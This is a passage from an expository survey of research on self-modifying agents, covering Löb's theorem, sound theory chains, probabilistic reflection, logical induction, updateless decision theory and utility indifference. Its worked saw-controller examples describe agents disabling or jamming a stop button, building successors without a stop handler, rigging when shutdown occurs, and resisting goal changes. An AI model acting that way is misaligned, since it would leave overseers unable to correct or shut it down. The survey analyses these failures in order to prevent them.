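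Suppose S₀ were inconsistent. Because a proof of a contradiction can be checked mechanically, ZFC would prove that S₀ is inconsistent, and from this it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, S₀ is too. The other theories in the chain are then also consistent, because if Sₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Sₙ would prove both that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent and that it is inconsistent. Each theory is also sound, since the only axiom it adds to Peano Arithmetic is true.

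The theories still get weaker with each rewrite, but the loss is much smaller than in the countdown. Logicians measure the strength of a theory by its proof-theoretic ordinal, roughly the longest kind of induction it can justify. These ordinals can fall only finitely many times, so from some point on every theory in the chain has the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that they all share the ordinal of Peano Arithmetic.

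A controller in this chain can approve its successor, but it cannot foresee that the chain will continue. Peano Arithmetic does not prove that every Sₙ proves the next theory consistent. If it did, S₀ would be inconsistent, by an argument like Löb's. The designers, reasoning outside the chain, know that every Sₙ does prove this, provided they believe that ZFC is consistent.

This is the best of the three repairs for a builder whose main concern is the stop button. The theories prove nothing false, the chain has no end, and the stop-button constraint has the required Π₁ form. The restriction to Π₁ statements excludes ordinary jobs such as "deliver this order eventually", though adding a deadline makes most of them checkable.

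Fallenstein and Soares extend the result to agents that maximise utility. The aim is for the parent to trust its successor's proofs that a new action is at least as good as the default, counted over all future steps. With discounting, a finite calculation can refute a false claim of this kind. Suppose utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the steps have weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. A new program earns 0.4 at every step and the default earns 0.5. After three steps the new program has 0.7, and even earning 1 at every later step would raise its total only to 0.95. The default already has about 0.97 after five steps, so the claim that the new program is at least as good is false. If the utilities and weights are computable fractions, each parent in the chain can trust such claims by its successor. Fallenstein and Soares still regard a fully satisfying solution as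 an open problem.

### Acting on statements that are only assertible

Weaver accepts Löb's theorem and changes what an agent needs before it may act. He adds a symbol to arithmetic, written here as ■, where ■A means that A is assertible, or that there is a perfect justification for asserting it. This justification can be any correct argument, not only a proof in one fixed theory.

Weaver's approach has to drop two familiar principles. One is release, the rule that ■A ("A is assertible") implies A. The other is the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain ■, so an agent may not assume that every sentence is either assertible or not assertible. Weaver keeps the converse of release, the rule that A implies ■A, which he calls capture.

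A version of the liar paradox shows why. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, capture would make it assertible, contradicting L. So L is false. With release, L would be true if it were assertible, so its falsity would imply that it is not assertible. But that is L itself, so L would be both true and false. Without release, the reasoning stops at "L is false" and no contradiction follows. Excluded middle would cause a separate problem by making 0=1 assertible.

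In exchange, the theory proves, as a single general sentence, that everything it proves is assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This does not violate Gödel's theorem, because without release the theory cannot infer from this that it is consistent.

Weaver then adds a rule for action, which he calls the box rule. If A permits some action, ■A permits it too. Suppose a controller knows it can prove the saw safe at any given step but cannot prove that the saw is safe at every step. It can still prove that this general claim is assertible, and the box rule lets it act on that. The rule also covers a case that earlier repairs miss, in which an agent can prove "either A is true or A is provable" but cannot prove either half. Each half makes A assertible, so the agent may act.

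Designers have some reason to accept the rule. Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, then for any false arithmetical sentence A, his system never proves A, ■A, ■■A, and so on.

To let an agent hand control to a successor, Weaver introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on forever. The first agent may act if it can prove that its goal G holds behind a stack of κ₁ boxes. The second needs κ₂ boxes, one fewer. If the first agent knows that its successor will act only on such a proof, it can add one box, because whatever the theory proves is assertible. This gives the first agent the κ₁ boxes it needs. All the agents reason in the same theory but need different numbers of boxes to act.

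No ordinary numbers satisfy all these equations, because a sequence of natural numbers cannot decrease forever. The axioms are consistent only because any single proof uses finitely many of them. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. His guarantee about false sentences applies to stacks of a definite height, and he assumes it also holds for the extended system.

The delegation scheme has a further problem if the goal is to press the call button. The first agent needs to know that its successor will take some permitted action, but activating a third agent counts as one. Each agent may therefore pass the job to the next, with a valid licence every time, without anyone calling the technician. The scheme seems to fail the procrastination test, although the box rule is still useful for an agent that takes its own actions.

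### Reflection in a theorem prover

These constructions began on paper, and it was not obvious that a computer could carry them out in full detail. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar addressed this in 2015 with *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*. HOL is higher-order logic, which several programs use to write and check formal proofs. The paper's method lets the theorem prover HOL4 go from "φ is provable in HOL" to φ itself and produce a checked proof of that step.

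"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" keeps all the axioms of higher-order logic (HOL) and adds the assumption that a very large infinite set exists, which provides enough room to build a model of HOL inside HOL. Everything that plain HOL proves is true in the model, and the method ensures that a statement φ means the same inside the model as outside. The extended system can therefore infer φ from a proof of φ in plain HOL. In effect, this implements in software one level of a hierarchy in which each system trusts only weaker ones. With an infinite series of such assumptions, the method extends to a form of Fallenstein's polymorphism.

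Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes one external and two internal reviews of this work. One internal reviewer did not count polymorphism as a contribution of the paper, since Fallenstein had proposed it earlier. According to the reply to Open Philanthropy, MIRI had selected the paper mainly for Kumar's work on the theorem prover. That seems the right reason to value the paper, because getting a machine to apply these ideas requires an implementation in which a checker can verify every step.

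### Giving up knowledge of one's own knowledge

Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* starts not from arithmetic but from the logics of knowledge and belief that economists and computer scientists use to describe rational agents. Ahrenbach points out that Löb's theorem can be derived in several popular ones once the agent can think about sentences that refer to themselves. These logics also include a principle that conflicts with the theorem, either that whatever an agent knows is true or that its beliefs are consistent. As a result, in S5, the most common logic of knowledge, such an agent would know every sentence, true or false.

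Ahrenbach's two logics drop positive introspection, the principle that an agent which knows something also knows that it knows it, and negative introspection, the principle that an agent which doesn't know something knows that it doesn't. They keep the principles that whatever an agent knows is true and that its beliefs are consistent. In place of introspection, one logic has the rule that an agent which believes φ doesn't also believe that it doesn't know φ. The other has a weaker rule, that such an agent doesn't know that it doesn't know φ.

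Dropping introspection blocks the derivation of Löb's theorem, but an agent that can refer to its own knowledge can still reach a contradiction. Let K be the sentence "the agent does not know K". If the agent knew K, then K would be true, because whatever is known is true, and so the agent would not know K. The agent therefore does not know K, which is what K says. This argument proves K, and both of Ahrenbach's logics include the rule that an agent knows whatever the logic proves. So the agent knows K, which is a contradiction. This is the paradox of the knower, and it does not require introspection. To escape it, the designer must restrict self-reference, weaken the principle that knowledge is true, or limit the rule that an agent knows every theorem. Weaver's system does the second by giving up release.

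Ahrenbach's theorems concern what one agent knows and believes. Even without the paradox, they would not tell a controller when to approve a successor.

### Four wishes

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper goes beyond endless rewriting and describes four things that an agent reasoning by proof should be able to do, but that Löb's theorem makes difficult.

- **Tile indefinitely.** The agent can approve successors of its own design forever, without falling below some chosen mathematical strength.
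- **Hold coherent general beliefs.** If it can prove that every instance of a claim is provable, it can accept the general claim.
- **Trust itself on reflection.** If it can prove that a proof of A exists, it can rely on A without writing the proof out.
- **Trust outside provers equally.** It can rely on another machine that uses the same theory as much as on itself.

Fallenstein's post *Naturalistic trust among AIs* describes a hypothetical AI that reasons in Peano Arithmetic and comes across an automatic theorem prover. The AI establishes that the prover also uses Peano Arithmetic. When the prover displays a lemma that would be very useful, the AI is in the same position as a parent whose successor reports a proof.

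The repairs grant these wishes to different degrees.

| Wish | Infinite descent | κ steps | Fallenstein's sound chain | Weaver's assertibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile indefinitely | Yes, but the theories prove a falsehood | Yes, for goals split into κ steps | Yes, for Π₁ goals | Yes, with κ's that no ordinary numbers fit |
| General beliefs | If the next theory proves every instance | Only if κ > 0 | If the next theory proves every instance, for Π₁ claims | The agent may act on the claim but not assert it |
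| Trust on reflection | For proofs in the next theory, not its own | Only if κ > 0 | For Π₁ claims proved in the next theory | The agent may act on A but not assert it |
| Outside provers | If the prover uses the next theory or a weaker one | Only if κ > 0 | The same, for Π₁ results | The agent may act on the result but not assert it |

Weaver's argument about codes of proofs rules out any repair that fully grants the second wish. Löb's theorem does the same for the third and fourth, if "rely on A" means proving A from the fact that A is provable. The remaining options, shown in the table, are to trust a slightly different theory or to permit action on less than a proof.

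The substitutes are often good enough. The prover in Fallenstein's example uses plain Peano Arithmetic, and a controller that reasons in U₀ or S₀ can prove that all the prover's Π₁ results are true. So if the lemma is that a new stop handler responds correctly to every possible record of presses, the controller can use it directly from the display. It would have to refuse the lemma only if its own theory were also plain Peano Arithmetic.

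## Trusting successors by probability instead of proof

A controller that maximises the expected number of planks can install a successor without proving anything about it, as long as it expects at least as many planks with the successor as without it. Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs, but this limit does not directly apply to what an agent can consider likely.

### Expecting instead of proving

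P('φ') is the agent's own expression for the probability it gives to φ. Under a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove "if P('φ') ≥ 0.9, then φ" would also be able to prove φ. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that this version is false. The statement 0=1 provides a counterexample. An agent that can apply the basic rules of probability to itself can prove that P('0=1') is below 0.9. A false statement implies every statement, so the agent can also prove "if P('0=1') ≥ 0.9, then 0=1", but it cannot prove 0=1.

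When probability replaces provability, the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails at fact C, the step from "ψ is provable" to "it is provable that ψ is provable", because this step loses a little precision. An agent that gives ψ a probability of at least 0.9 may be certain only that this probability is at least 0.8999. The gap can be arbitrarily small, but the proof works only if it is zero.

This removes an obstacle without showing that the parent has any reason to trust its successor. Suppose the successor will run whichever planner it rates highest, and the parent expects that rating to be 1,040 planks. The rating tells the parent something about the month's output only if such ratings are right on average. With E for the parent's expectation and E′ for the successor's, the parent needs

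E[planks | E′[planks] = 1,040] ≈ 1,040.

This requirement is closely related to what philosophers call the Reflection principle. In *Reflection introspection and book*, Zollman (2025) states the principle as the claim that a coherent agent's degrees of belief must match its estimates of its future degrees of belief. Defenders argue that anyone who violates the principle will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Critics reply that this argument assumes the agent is certain what its own degrees of belief are. That certainty leads to paradox for an agent that can reason about its own code.

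### Probabilities about probabilities

An agent that is certain of its own probabilities cannot consistently assign one to the sentence "You assign this sentence a probability below 30 per cent." If the agent assigns it less than 30 per cent, the sentence is true and should have been given 100 per cent. If the agent assigns it 30 per cent or more, the sentence is false and should have been given 0.

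In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that an agent can avoid the paradox by being very slightly unsure of its own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem of 1936, which says that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Their probability assignment satisfies a reflection condition for every sentence φ and all a and b:

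if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Here P(φ) is the probability that the system actually assigns to φ. If this probability lies strictly between two bounds, the system is certain that it does. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's post about the result, applies this to the paradoxical sentence. The system gives the sentence a probability of 0.3 and is certain that this value lies between, say, 0.2999 and 0.3001. It assigns a 30 per cent chance to the value being slightly under 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance to it being slightly over. The sentence is true if the value is under 0.3 and false otherwise, so 0.3 is the right probability for it.

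The system can therefore make arbitrarily precise statements about its probabilities, but not always exact ones. One commenter on the post considered this a minor limitation, since programmers already avoid testing decimal numbers for exact equality.

A fixed-point theorem shows that one assignment of probabilities can satisfy the condition for all sentences at once. The theorem gives no method for computing that assignment. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version and had worked out how a self-modifying agent would use it.

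A reader then found a decision that the system can get wrong. Let G be the sentence "P('G') < 0.1", which has probability 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing otherwise, while option B always pays 5. Option A is worth 9 on average, but an agent can satisfy the reflection condition and still choose B. If it is certain that it will choose B, the condition hardly restricts its beliefs about what would happen if it chose A. It may believe that G would probably be true then, which makes A look worth less than 5, so it chooses B, as it was certain it would. An agent could reject a good rewrite in the same way.

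The reflection condition describes the system from outside, and it also limits what the system can believe about itself. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a system satisfying the condition must assign probability zero to the combined claim that its own probabilities are coherent and that they obey an inner version of the condition. A parent whose successor uses the same probability assignment must therefore assign zero to that claim about the successor. The result also ended a plan to start from a small probability and raise it by repeated updating.

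### Certain that the call will go out

*Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, says that Christiano's system is also subject to a probabilistic form of the procrastination paradox, in which every version of an agent leaves a task to a later one. It adds that nobody was known to have settled whether the system overcomes the Löbian obstacle.

A simplified argument uses the saw's call button. Let pₙ be the probability that the call goes out at step n or later. Suppose the controller presses the button at step n if pₙ₊₁ is below 1 and waits otherwise.

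1. Suppose pₙ were below 1.
2. Every call at step n+1 or later is also a call at step n or later, so pₙ₊₁ would be below 1 too.
3. The controller would then press the button at step n, which makes pₙ equal to 1.
4. This contradicts the supposition, so pₙ is 1 for every n.

Every version therefore waits. The system can be certain that the call goes out at some step and also certain, for each particular step, that it does not go out then. No finite collection of these beliefs contains a contradiction, so a coherent system can hold them all. Valuing later calls less solves the problem here, as it does when the system relies on proofs.

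### A market in sentences

Christiano's system starts with a complete assignment of probabilities that no machine can calculate. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, instead describes a reasoner, called a logical inductor, that starts with poor probabilities and improves them by calculating for longer.

The reasoner's probabilities work like prices in a stock market. Each sentence of arithmetic is a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true, and its price on day n is the probability the reasoner gives it that day. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves more and more theorems. As Levine explains, the defining condition is that no trader that calculates its trades in polynomial time can make unlimited profit while risking only a bounded amount. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

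The older standard of rationality required that no set of bets could guarantee the agent a loss. Demski and colleagues point out that this is too strict for an agent that is still calculating, because anyone who has calculated further can win bets against it. A logical inductor only has to avoid being easy to exploit.

Self-trust follows from the market condition. Suppose today's price for "the new stop handler never misses a press" is 0.6, although the market predicts 0.8 for tomorrow. A trader can buy today and sell tomorrow. If mistakes of this kind went on forever and followed a pattern that a trader could calculate, the trader's profits would have no limit. Such gaps must therefore shrink towards zero. For a quantity X and a later day f(n), the theorem says that

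Eₙ(X) ≈ Eₙ(E_f(n)(X)),

with an error that vanishes as n grows. The reasoner's present estimate of X matches what it expects its later estimate to be. There is a conditional version as well. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later give φ a probability above p, the reasoner already considers φ at least about that likely. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that this version allows only limited-precision access to the later beliefs. Suppositions about exact prices would bring back sentences like the one about 30 per cent.

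This is close to what the parent needs, and unlike Christiano's assignment, a machine can compute it. But the guarantee holds only in the limit. Each mispriced share earns a trader at most 1, so unlimited profit requires infinitely many mistakes, and the condition allows any finite number of them. Demski and colleagues say that the early beliefs can be almost anything.

The theorem does not bound the error on any given day, whether the controller is considering a rewrite on day 30 or day 3,000,000. The controller therefore cannot tell from the theorem whether it has already made its last serious mistake. A market can recover from a bad price because trading continues the next day, but if a rewrite removes the stop handler, there may be nothing left to correct the mistake. The theorem also covers only later stages of one reasoning process, so trusting a successor that runs a different program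 requires a separate argument.

### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

Abram Demski lost interest in the logical approach because probabilistic results seemed to him strong enough and relied on devices that looked less suspicious. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than have the system prove a safety condition for each action. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter when agents cooperate.

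"Understanding Trust", his 2025 paper with Hsia and Rapoport, says that one agent trusts another if, given a particular set of possible modifications to the other agent, it doesn't prefer to make any of them. The authors call their results mathematical sketches.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. The standard example is a bet on a fair coin, offered by someone who predicts the agent perfectly. On heads, the predictor asks for $10. On tails, the predictor pays $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10). An agent following most other decision theories would refuse to pay after seeing heads, so before the toss it would want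 to rewrite itself to pay. A UDT agent doesn't need to rewrite itself because it already pays on heads.

The theory has two versions, and both use the agent's original probabilities:

- UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy, a table with one action for every possible observation, so as to maximise E[u | my policy is π].
- UDT 1.0 chooses one entry at a time. For observation o it maximises E[u | my response to o is a].

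In the model, a self-modifying action forces certain entries of the table to take certain values. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing, such as a robot pretending to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. Replacing every self-modifying action with its counterpart and filling in the forced entries directly gives a table with no self-modification and the same outward behaviour.

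The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes that expected utility depends only on outward behaviour. Every policy that includes rewrites then has the same expected utility as some policy without them, so the agent never strictly prefers a rewrite. The theorem fails without this fairness assumption, because somebody could pay the saw's owner a bonus for running a controller written in a different language. The assumption also excludes an ordinary reason for rewriting, which is that a faster routine uses less electricity.

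Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one enormous calculation. There is no later decision to trust.

UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability 0.9, pressing red has an expected value of $4.50 and pressing green only $1, so it presses red. It would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

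The simplest theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes that such cases don't occur. It requires that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good when the agent considers it alone. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", since it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good. Their main theorem replaces it with five narrower assumptions.

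| Assumption | What it means for the saw | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A rewrite fixes one future response, such as "slow down if the timber is wet", and cannot force another rewrite | The proof does not cover a new planner or a chain of rewrites |
| Fine-grained fairness | Fixing the response now is worth the same as pretending to fix it and later responding that way anyway | The controller may rewrite itself because the act of rewriting brings a reward |
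| Faith in joint argmax | The controller expects "whatever I later calculate to be best" to be worth at least as much as the best combination it can identify now | It may tie its own hands for fear of choosing badly later |
| Action coordination | The controller is certain that the later action which is best alone also belongs to the best combination | The red and green buttons |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The controller is certain that it will go on choosing by UDT 1.0 | It may rewrite itself to guard against a change in how it decides |

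The proof shows that a rewrite has no advantage over leaving the decision open. Fairness means that fixing "slow down" this morning is worth the same as pretending to fix it and slowing down anyway, which cannot be worth more than the best combination of a present action and a later response. Suppose that combination is worth 940 planks. Faith in joint argmax means that the controller expects at least 940 planks if its later response will be the one from that combination, even before it knows which response that is. Coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure then imply that its later self will choose that response without a rewrite.

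Here the parent trusts a decision it has not predicted, as it must when its successor is more capable. But it needs a remarkably good estimate of that decision's value. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The proof also uses expectations about the agent's own expectations, which requires something like Christiano's system, which is not practical to compute.

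They believe they could relax the limit on rewrites considerably, though not remove it for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will not have seen all the consequences at any finite time.

"Does not strictly prefer" also includes indifference, so the theorem allows the controller to delete its stop handler if it expects the same number of planks either way. The probabilities are the agent's own, so it may be badly mistaken about the effects of a rewrite and still satisfy every assumption.

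The paper also includes corrigibility in this scheme, as a case where an AI trusts people and does not want to interfere when they come to modify it, but gives no theorem for that case. A controller that counts only planks does not trust its operators in this sense, because it would prefer to change their decision to install the noise goal.

A more realistic theorem would combine UDT with logical induction, but the two conflict because UDT relies on the agent's earliest probabilities, which are a logical inductor's worst. Demski and colleagues suggest that the agent should act as if it had updated on its later calculations unless it sees a good reason not to. To do that, it must treat its future beliefs as possible observations, but a sentence listing all those beliefs is far too long for the inductor to have assigned it a probability. Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for such long sentences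 that make each day's change in probabilities an ordinary update on new evidence. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few further conditions will be enough for a tiling theorem.

### How small risks add up

A parent that relies on probability also accepts some risk with each rewrite. Suppose the controller counts losing the stop constraint as a loss of 10,000 planks. If a rewrite adds 40 planks and has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing the constraint, the expected loss is only 10 planks, so the controller makes the rewrite. If the risks are independent, the probability that the constraint survives n such rewrites is 0.999ⁿ.

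| Rewrites | Chance that the constraint survives at 0.1% risk each | Risk per rewrite that gives 99% survival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | Practically none | 1 in 100 million |

Testing can hardly confirm risks this small. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, the designers would need about 300,000 independent trials without failure, all on rewrites like those the controller will later make.

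The failures would probably not be independent. If every version inherits the same checking routine, most of the risk may come from one flaw in it. If the only risk is a 0.1 per cent chance that the routine has a flaw which lets the first bad rewrite through, the constraint has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites.

Gradual drift, by contrast, can make failure certain even when each rewrite carries little risk. Each rewrite might slow the controller's loop slightly, until one of the next 1,000 makes the motor miss its deadline for stopping. If every rewrite is equally likely to be that one, each has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing the failure, but the constraint is certain to fail within the 1,000. Designers therefore can't work out the total risk of a chain from the average risk per rewrite unless they also know how the failures are related. They can still set an upper limit,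 because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. If each of 1,000 rewrites has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the total risk is at most 1 per cent, however the failures are related.

But those separate chances must apply to the rewrites the controller adopts, which it selects from many candidates. If it considers 10,000 harmful candidates and its check wrongly passes 0.1 per cent of them, about ten will pass. Programs that skip reading the button have more time for cutting, so the harmful candidates may also have the highest forecasts. A more capable search will find more of them. Once the controller has adopted one, its next check may be worse, which would raise the risk of later rewrites.

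An endless chain of rewrites can be fairly safe only if the risk from each one falls quickly enough. If rewrite k carries a risk of 0.001/k², the total over infinitely many rewrites is about 0.16 per cent. The hundredth rewrite would have to be 10,000 times safer than the first, although a more capable program probably wrote it and people may understand it less well.

Soares and Fallenstein compare the confidence needed here with the confidence required in autopilot software, for which engineers often use formal logic. Proof has its own risks, but the same risks apply to every rewrite. A controller could use probability to estimate planks and still require a proof that each new program leaves its fixed stop handler intact.

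## Making an agent indifferent to correction

A controller that counts only planks still gains by keeping people away from the button, even if every rewrite leaves the stop handler intact. Utility indifference is meant to remove that gain. The designers add a correction to the utility function so that the agent's expected utility is the same whether or not someone presses the button.

### The detonator

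In *Utility indifference*, Stuart Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it had turned against people. An ordinary AI would plan to seize the detonator first. An AI that valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding would leave the detonator alone, because skipping that step makes its plan simpler and more likely to work.

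Armstrong's method ties the explosion to a random event, such as a quantum measurement that nearly always comes out the same way. The designers then adjust the utility of each possible future with an explosion. Among the futures that share its history up to the measurement, they subtract the average utility of those with an explosion and add the average utility of those without one. They can do this without understanding the utility function. Armstrong proved that, until the measurement, the agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability of an explosion.

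A cruder idea is to make the AI believe that nobody will ever press the button. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, objects that false beliefs could have unpredictable effects in a very capable AI. Indifference produces much the same behaviour without changing the AI's beliefs. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, compare two gamblers. One is certain that a coin will land tails, and the other receives a fixed sum if it lands heads, whatever bets he has made. Both will bet on tails at any odds.

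### A worked example

Soares and colleagues put the idea into a model with three steps. The agent takes an action a₁, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and takes a second action a₂. With U_N for the normal utility function and U_S for the one that rewards shutting down, the combined function is

- U = U_N if nobody has pressed the button,
- U = U_S + f(a₁) if someone has,

where the correction is

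f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

Suppose the saw's task is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 1. The chance of a press is 0.3, and disabling the button costs 0.5. Without the correction, the controller compares two values:

- Leaving the button alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3
- Disabling it: 10 − 0.5 = 9.5

It disables the button. If it leaves the button alone, the formula gives a correction of 10 − 1 = 9, and the comparison becomes:

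- Leaving the button alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (1 + 9) = 10
- Disabling it: 9.5, as before, because nobody can press it and collect the correction

Now the controller leaves the button alone.

The designers could try to get the same result by choosing one fixed value for shutdown. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will prevent a press if this value is too low and cause one if it is too high. In this example, their formula puts the lower limit at about 8.33. Above 10, the controller would rather be shut down than work. Values between these limits are safe for now, but if the loss from disabling the button were only 0.1, the lower limit would rise to about 9.67.

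A fixed value also becomes outdated. If a large order raises the task's value to 20 while shutdown stays at 10, leaving the button alone is worth 17 and disabling it is worth 19.5. The formula avoids this because the agent recalculates the correction, which would rise from 9 to 19.

Once someone has pressed the button, the correction is a constant that no later action can change, so the agent does whatever U_S ranks highest and shuts down. Before then, the two U_S terms cancel on average, which leaves

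E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

The controller therefore chooses the same first action as a plank-counter that is sure nobody will press the button. It will not give up even one plank to prevent a press or to preserve the button.

### Repairs and successors

Suppose sawdust has jammed the button, and clearing it would lower the task's value from 10 to 9.9. If the controller leaves the button jammed, its expected value is 10. If it clears the button, the correction falls to 8.9, and its expected value is 9.9 whether or not the button is pressed, so it leaves the button jammed.

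The same thing happens when the controller builds a successor. For example, including the stop handler might lower the score by 0.1, while a saw that keeps running after a press might score −1,000 under the shutdown function.

| Action | Task value if nobody presses | Shutdown value after a press | Correction | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the jammed button alone | 10 | No press can register | None | 10 |
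| Clear the jammed button | 9.9 | 1 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Build a successor with the stop handler | 9.9 | 1 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Build a successor without it | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The controller prefers the successor that ignores the button, because the correction cancels the −1,000 the designers meant as a deterrent and adds the 0.1 saved. Soares and colleagues proved in general that the agent takes the option that is better for its normal task, however small the advantage and however large the loss as measured by U_S. This violates the requirement that the agent build only successors that also obey the button.

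The failure is hard to repair because it follows from the design's main attraction, which is that the agent behaves exactly like a maximiser of U_N before a press. Such a maximiser has no use for a stop handler. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists wanting to keep the switch through self-modification as part of the aim, so by that standard the 2015 function only partly achieves the aim.

An acceptance rule that requires proof of the stop constraint would reject the successor without a handler. Indifference would remove the controller's reason to bolt a shutter over the button. Together they cover the saw's own code fairly well. But the rule cannot make the controller clear a jammed button, and it may miss a loading arm that ignores the stop command.

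The timing of the correction also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2017) examines a naive version that compensates the agent with what it would expect at the moment it reaches the button. The agent may still gain by avoiding that moment or by turning itself into an agent with no button. Carey suggests basing the compensation on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

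### Pressing the button on bad news

An agent that plans as if nobody will press the button can also profit from controlling when somebody does. In an example by Soares and colleagues, a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so its expected payoff is 5 if it only watches. It could also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected payoff given no press is 10. The correction term raises the payoff after a press to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

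The arm only removes tails from the cases the agent uses to calculate the correction, without making heads more likely. An agent without access to its own button could do something worse by committing itself to cause damage whenever it is unlucky, so that people shut it down. It would also want to stop people from pressing the button after good news, perhaps by changing the people.

Soares and colleagues thought this failure might be easier to fix than the successor failure, if the agent reasoned about what would have happened instead of what a button press indicates. Armstrong and O'Rourke later worked out two such methods. In their example, a robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to adults, and it later earns rewards for serving drinks to people who wear them, so it gives everyone a wristband. One repair bases the reward on whether the customer would have had a wristband if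 the robot had always checked identity cards. The robot cannot influence that, so the repair prevents the manipulation. But the actual wristband no longer controls the reward, which would be a serious drawback for a stop button.

The other repair is to count the reward for drinks only when a person has checked the customer's card, which happens at random 1 per cent of the time. The robot can't affect or predict those checks, so it does best by treating every customer as if a check were coming.

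### Changing the goal

Stopping the saw is only one kind of correction, and the operators may prefer to give it a different goal. In 2015 Armstrong extended indifference to this case. When the agent changes from utility function u to v, its new utility becomes

v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change fails).

Suppose the controller expects 1,000 planks if it keeps its goal, and 400 points on a different scale if it gets a new goal that also counts noise. After the change, it counts its score under the new goal, minus 400, plus 1,000, so it expects 1,000 either way. A Gödel machine would lock the maintenance port to keep the new goal out, but this controller won't if doing so would lose it even one plank. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) describes the compensation in general as the difference between the two expected values.

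Before the change, however, the controller gives no weight to the goal it will have afterwards. On the last evening under the old goal, it would tear out the saw's silencer to cut one extra plank. Armstrong accepts that indifference requires this behaviour. He also accepts that the agent might not maintain the mechanism that updates its goals, or might build helpers without one.

The formula works only if the change could fail, so Armstrong sends the signal through a random device with a tiny chance of blocking it. If the agent knew that the signal would get through, it would have to average over an impossible case, which in the 2010 version means dividing zero by zero.

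### What keeping the property demands of the goal

In *Corrigibility thoughts I*, Armstrong asks what would make an agent preserve its corrigibility as it builds successors. His example is an AI that makes paperclips and will almost certainly receive orders to make staples instead. It can buy shares in a paperclip company and give up the right to trade them, or keep the right to exchange them for shares in a staple company. If it lets a helper manage the money, choosing one that cares only about paperclips amounts to giving up that right, while choosing a corrigible one amounts to keeping it. Requiring an agent to preserve corrigibility in its successors therefore also requires it to keep its options open.

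The AI then gets some worse choices. The table gives their value for each goal, and "or" marks a choice that the AI can leave until later.

| Option | Value for paperclips | Value for staples |
|---|---|---|
| A: paperclip shares, no trading | 100 | 0 |
| B: shares it can exchange | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 |
| C: slightly more paperclip shares, but the staple company and most of the world are destroyed | 101 | −1,000,000 |
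| D: similar destruction, with some choice left | 101 or 0 | −1,000,000 or −999,000 |

An indifferent AI prefers C to B, even if it is nearly certain to become a staple-maker. A general preference for flexibility does not help, because D is flexible but disastrous. Armstrong concludes that the AI must care at least a little, from the start, about every goal it might later receive. Otherwise, extra options can worsen its expected results. He warns that the limits of his model are unclear.

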